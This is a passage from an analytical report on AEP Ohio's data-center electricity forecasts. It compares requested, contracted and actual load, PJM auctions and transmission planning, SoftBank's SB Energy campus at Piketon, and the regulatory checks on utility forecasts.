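The dates also rule out much of the connection between these prices and AEP Ohio's unsigned load. The three auctions bought capacity for June 2025 through May 2028. PJM based the second and third on its 2025 forecast, for which AEP had placed its unsigned Ohio load in 2030. The 11.1 GW in the next submission did not start until 2031, and PJM's new rule also keeps non-firm load out of the auctions. If AEP Ohio's requests raised these prices, the increase came mainly from projects with signed agreements. For 2027 those requests totaled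 3,423 MW, while PJM included 13,018 MW of data-center load beyond existing use in the third auction for the whole region.

The newest auction, for the year starting June 2028, was the first to use the 2026 forecast, which applied stricter rules about contracts. Monitoring Analytics still counted 16,436 MW of additional data-center load in that auction, more than in any of the previous three, so the stricter rules evidently did not eliminate the cost.

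Unsigned load could matter more for transmission, because PJM plans lines further ahead. Its latest planning cycle used 2031 as the study year, which is also the first year with unsigned load in AEP's forecast. Overestimating load would not necessarily have made the 765-kilovolt line to central Ohio a mistake, because the customers that signed need it too. The further regional project for applicants at the back of the queue was at greater risk of being unnecessary, because customers signed for well under the roughly 8,670 MW that AEP Ohio had expected to serve without that project.

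### The transmission rider and the appeal

The association had better evidence of a forecasting error at AEP Ohio in a separate case about the Basic Transmission Cost Rider, the surcharge for the transmission grid. AEP Ohio sets the rates by dividing each customer class's share of the cost by the class's expected use. For 2025–26 it forecast a 27% increase in the billed demand of a class of smaller businesses, such as restaurants, offices and churches. In the second quarter of 2025, actual demand was 18.9% below the forecast, according to the association's consultants.

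In March 2026 the PUCO's staff found that AEP Ohio had "significantly overstated" expected electricity use in four customer classes that contain no very large data centers, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Staff Validates OMA Findings* (2026). The staff also found that the utility had counted data-center growth several times, once in the class where most of it belonged and again in small-business classes. AEP Ohio accepted the staff's corrected figures and rates and agreed to file an update by July 15, 2026.

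This account comes from a press release by a party to the dispute, but the utility accepted the corrections, which makes a substantial error credible. The error was in a forecast used to set rates. It is a reason to check AEP Ohio's other load figures, but it does not show that AEP also counted data centers twice in its requests to PJM, where the adjustments are listed separately and PJM removes existing data-center load from its model to prevent overlap.

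The association and other groups of large energy users have also challenged the tariff itself in the Ohio Supreme Court, where the appeal was pending in February 2026. They object that AEP Ohio singled out one industry and never gave the PUCO concrete evidence for the 30,000 MW. The contracts signed since the PUCO's decision support their doubts about the number, but may carry little weight in a review of whether the commissioners had enough evidence at the time. AEP Ohio can also answer that it had admitted the load was uncertain and asked for the tariff for that reason.

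### AEP Ohio's promise to count only signed load

AEP Ohio responded to the association's report by saying it was updating its forecasts "to report only the load that data center owners have signed contracts for", Utility Dive reported in February 2026. That change would address the objection about projects that drop out before signing, but would not settle what percentage of the contracted load to count.

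Replacing the 11.1 GW of studied load with the signed 5,642 MW, and keeping the 85%, would lower AEP Ohio's eventual addition from 22,272 MW to about 16,000 MW. That is still 40% more than the most AEP requested for the utility in 2024, because customers with older contracts account for most of the addition.

It is not yet clear whether AEP's request in the autumn of 2026 included only load under signed contracts. *Inputs and Modeling* (Mooney, 2026) described a stricter process for the 2027 forecast, which PJM is due to publish around January. PJM planned to get an independent forecast of data-center demand and to let states review the utilities' requests informally. It also wanted utilities to report each project's owner, location, stage, permits and financial obligations, which should make it easier to see how much of AEP's forecast is under contract.

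## How well signed contracts predict electricity use

AEP Ohio's promise to count only signed load treats contracts as a guide to how much electricity data centers will use. A contract is better evidence than a request, because a customer that signs one loses money by backing out. But after the signing, AEP Ohio still has to build the connection, and the customer has to fill its building with computers. The public figures for each stage come from different years:

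| Stage | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | over 30,000 MW | 2024 |
| Studied | 13,022.7 MW | September 2025 |
| Contracted | 17,861 MW, including 5,642 MW under the tariff | February 2026 |
| Connected | unclear | |
| In use | about 600 MW, central Ohio only | 2024 |

A data center counts as connected once it can draw power from the grid, though it may draw very little at first. Contracted load is larger than studied load because most of it comes from customers who signed before the tariff and did not need a 2025 study.

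The 600 MW figure is probably out of date. Prabhakar's brief covers events up to February 2026 and puts use at "roughly 600 megawatts today", but he cites articles from May 2024 and August 2025. AEP Ohio gave the same number for 2024 in its testimony. If use kept growing as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, it would have reached about 1,500 MW in 2026. The load under contract is about 30 times the 600 MW figure and 12 times the extrapolated one.

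Most of the contracted load is not due yet, so these ratios do not measure how many contracts fail. Customers that signed under the tariff cannot expect power before about the end of 2031, and AEP told PJM in 2025 to expect only about 7.6 GW of additions in AEP Ohio's territory by 2030. Prabhakar puts Ohio's data-center demand in 2030 at no more than 3.7 GW, also based on signed agreements. His estimate may be lower because he used an older set of contracts, but forecasters can also disagree about how quickly customers will use what they have reserved. To find out how well contracts predict use, AEP Ohio would have to compare all the contracts from one year with the same customers' metered peaks several years later. It will be able to do this first with the contracts signed before the tariff.

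Sales figures show that data centers are opening. AEP's retail sales rose 7.5% in 2025, and sales to businesses and industry rose nearly 10%, according to Utility Dive. The company attributed the growth mainly to data centers in Indiana, Texas and Ohio, and to industry in Texas. But annual sales measure total energy use, not how much of their contracted capacity customers use at the peak.

### AEP's contracted load across all its states

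AEP had 28 GW under contract in October 2025 and another 190 GW of requests, according to Reportify's *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2025 Operating Earnings*, a copy of the company's release. Contracts thus covered about 13% of everything customers had asked for. The contracted total then tripled within a year:

| Date | Contracted load | Main source of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 GW | |
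| February 2026 | 56 GW | Texas (23 GW) |
| May 2026 | 63 GW | Texas and Ohio |
| October 2026 | 84 GW | SB Energy's project in Ohio |

AEP's chief executive, William Fehrman, said in February that the load was "not speculative" because customers had signed for all of it, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). But AEP counts load under letters of agreement as well as electric service agreements. All 36 GW in Texas, almost two thirds of the February total, was under letters of agreement. In Ohio, these letters include no minimum charges.

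In May, AEP described its company-wide total of 63 GW as load expected by 2030, according to MarketBeat. That cutoff probably explains why AEP reported only 15 GW for all its PJM utilities in February, when AEP Ohio alone had contracts for 17.9 GW. Much of AEP Ohio's load arrives after 2030, so the two totals cannot be compared directly. WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026) mistakenly described the 63 GW as power that AEP would generate.

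Texas is the nearest comparison to Ohio. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires very large customers to pay for a study, show that they control a site and disclose competing requests. AEP Texas's load under letters of agreement rose from 13 GW in the fall of 2025 to 36 GW in February 2026. AEP's chief financial officer said that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for more than half of its Texas data-center load. The Texas figures count contracts, so they can't be compared directly with Ohio's fall from 30 GW to 13 GW, which was in requests. AEP Ohio's contracted load also rose, by 46% in the tariff's first round.

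The Texas increase is limited evidence that financial commitments do not drive data centers away, because a letter of agreement is usually a lighter commitment than a service contract. Both Texas counts also date from after the law passed, so they do not show how many requests the law removed.

### The 10.4 GW SB Energy project

A single Ohio project accounts for 10.4 GW of the latest increase in AEP's contracted load, which grew by about 15 GW, or 22%, to 84 GW, Howland reported. The customer, SB Energy, is part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It plans to build a data-center campus at and around a former uranium-enrichment plant in Piketon, in southern Ohio.

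The project is almost twice the size of all the load customers signed for in the tariff's first round. Adding it to the February total would bring AEP Ohio's contracted load to about 28.3 GW, close to what customers had only asked about in 2024. More than a third of that load would depend on SB Energy.

AEP counts both kinds of agreement in its total, so the project's inclusion doesn't show which one SB Energy signed. An electric service agreement on the tariff's terms would give SB Energy a minimum demand of 8,840 MW after its ramp-up, while a letter of agreement alone would commit it to no minimum. The tariff should cover the campus, since AEP Ohio requires its application process for all new data-center requests, inside and outside central Ohio. But AEP said in March 2026 that it and SB Energy would give details of a "proposed cost-recovery approach" in later regulatory filings, so the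 campus could still get special terms.

SB Energy has separately committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission. That is about $400,000 per megawatt, compared with the $320 per megawatt that an average project would have paid to stay in the queue in 2025. If SB Energy spends this money, it will have a strong reason to finish the campus.

The power would come from new plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes 10 GW of generation connected to the local grid, 9.2 GW of it gas-fired, with $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the gas plants. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that the planned gas capacity had grown to about 10.2 GW by October. The Department of Energy said SB Energy has promised to offer any surplus to other customers.

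PJM's federal filing places gas-fired generation at the other end of a proposed 51-mile transmission line from the campus (Salley, 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*). The campus would therefore draw its power through the grid and add to the peak there, even though it would bring roughly as much generation as it uses. Other data centers may bypass the grid. In November 2026, state regulators approved permits for two gas plants that will serve only data-center campuses in central Ohio (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). If those campuses never draw on AEP Ohio's wires, AEP Ohio's load figures won't include their electricity use.

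AEP Ohio expects to start delivering power to Piketon in 2029, about two years before the earliest date it offered to applicants in the 2025 queue. With PJM's minimum ramp-up of three years, the campus would not draw its full 10.4 GW before about 2032. The schedule depends on several approvals. In mid-October PJM was still planning its study of the project. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which must approve the line before construction, had scheduled a hearing for October 27, the day before AEP announced the 84 GW total. SB Energy had applied to the US Army Corps of Engineers for another permit in May, according to the company's notice to the federal permitting council, *Portsmouth Data Center*.

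The project's size is also unsettled. PJM's filing gives about 9,570 MW of demand, 830 MW less than AEP's figure. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but the gap is larger than central Ohio's entire data-center load in 2024.

The campus's local tax terms are the clearest sign that it could end up smaller. Pike County (2026) published a draft on November 18 and asked for public comment before reaching a final agreement with SB Energy. The draft lists the AI company OpenAI as the tenant and allows up to 17 buildings, which would average about 612 MW each if all 17 were built to use the full 10.4 GW. SB Energy would pay $1.5 billion in exchange for property-tax exemptions if it built all 17. It would owe $120 million of that even if no building operated, but the other $1.38 billion would shrink if it built fewer.

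The Piketon project has a named tenant and a promise to pay for transmission, which make it much firmer than a project that only had a place in the old queue. But it is far larger than anything SB Energy has built. The company's notice lists 13 projects, finished or under construction, with a combined 5.8 GW of power infrastructure.

### What a minimum bill secures

The tariff's terms make sense only if some data centers will use less electricity than they reserve. The minimum bill secures money for the grid but doesn't require customers to use the electricity they reserve.

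Customers have signed contracts for 17,861 MW, but their minimum payments cover less than that. They signed for 12,219 MW of the total, or 68%, before the new terms, and the minimum for those contracts is 60% of capacity. The minimum for the newer contracts is 85%. At those minimums, customers would pay for the wires as if they drew about 12.1 GW once their ramp-ups ended. Collateral under the new tariff covers only half of the minimum charges, so a bankrupt customer could still leave AEP Ohio with unpaid bills.

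If every signed project opens on time, PJM's usual assumption of 70% use gives a similar figure, 12.5 GW, which is more than 5 GW below the contracted total.

Some contracts provide for lower use at the peak. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, has 17 GW of large load under contract, including a 3.2 GW OpenAI data center near Savannah, Georgia. The OpenAI contract includes 1 GW of flexible demand for reducing peaks, Southern's first such provision with a data center, according to *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026). If OpenAI cut its use by the full gigawatt, the data center would add 2.2 GW to the peak, or 69% of its contracted load. A planner who counted all 3.2 GW would then overestimate the peak, even though OpenAI had built everything it promised.

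On-site power can have the same effect. WYSU reported that AEP Ohio's fuel-cell agreements in central Ohio run for six years with Amazon Web Services and 15 years with Cologix. The Cologix agreement could outlast the transmission shortage that prompted it, and some of Cologix's demand could stay off the grid after the new lines are ready.

A dispute over four other AEP utilities suggests how overestimating electricity use can become costly. Appalachian Power, Indiana Michigan Power, Kentucky Power and Wheeling Power supply their own generating capacity instead of buying it in PJM's auctions. A rule limits how much of their surplus they can sell in PJM's market, and AEP asked for a waiver to let them sell up to 750 MW in an additional auction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission denied the request in February 2026, Utility Dive reported.

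PJM's market monitor and a group of independent power producers had opposed the waiver, saying the utilities appeared to be unloading capacity acquired for data centers that never came. The commission attributed the surplus to AEP's "own business decisions" and said the company had procured more capacity than it needed. The finding supports the claim that AEP overbought, but does not establish that missing data centers were the cause, or that any of them had signed contracts. The power producers also had a commercial reason to object, since AEP's surplus would have competed with their own capacity. AEP had argued that the sale would help PJM's supply and reduce its customers' fuel charges, and PJM supported the request.

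AEP Ohio could not make quite the same mistake, because it does not acquire generating capacity for its customers. If its data centers did not arrive, it would be left with underused transmission lines, and the minimum charges would cover part of their cost.

### Outside checks on the numbers

Utilities know much more about their customers' plans than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts hard to challenge. In April 2026 slides for a Pennsylvania Senate committee, PJM (2026) listed state and outside reviews, along with a requirement that utilities sign nondisclosure agreements so they can share customer data with PJM. The shared data could reveal that a project has applied in two territories, even if its developer doesn't mention it.

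PJM's requirement that near-term customers make a financial commitment should keep out most casual inquiries, but it would not correct an estimate of how much electricity a committed customer will use. The outside review of the data-center industry may be more useful for that, because every utility could have genuine contracts while their combined forecasts still added up to more data centers than the industry could build and equip.

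Ohio regulators issued another data-center order in August 2026, but it concerns who supplies the electricity and is not a check of this kind. A data center must give 180 days' notice before it returns to the default supply, which AEP Ohio buys for customers without a supplier of their own, according to PUCO (2026). AEP Ohio will then buy that customer's power through a separate auction or on the spot market and charge it the full cost. Without this rule, a very large data center could switch to the default supply and raise its price for households. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) incorrectly reported that data centers would have to notify AEP Ohio when they planned to increase their use. The order requires no notice from a data center that stays with its own supplier, even if it doubles its use.
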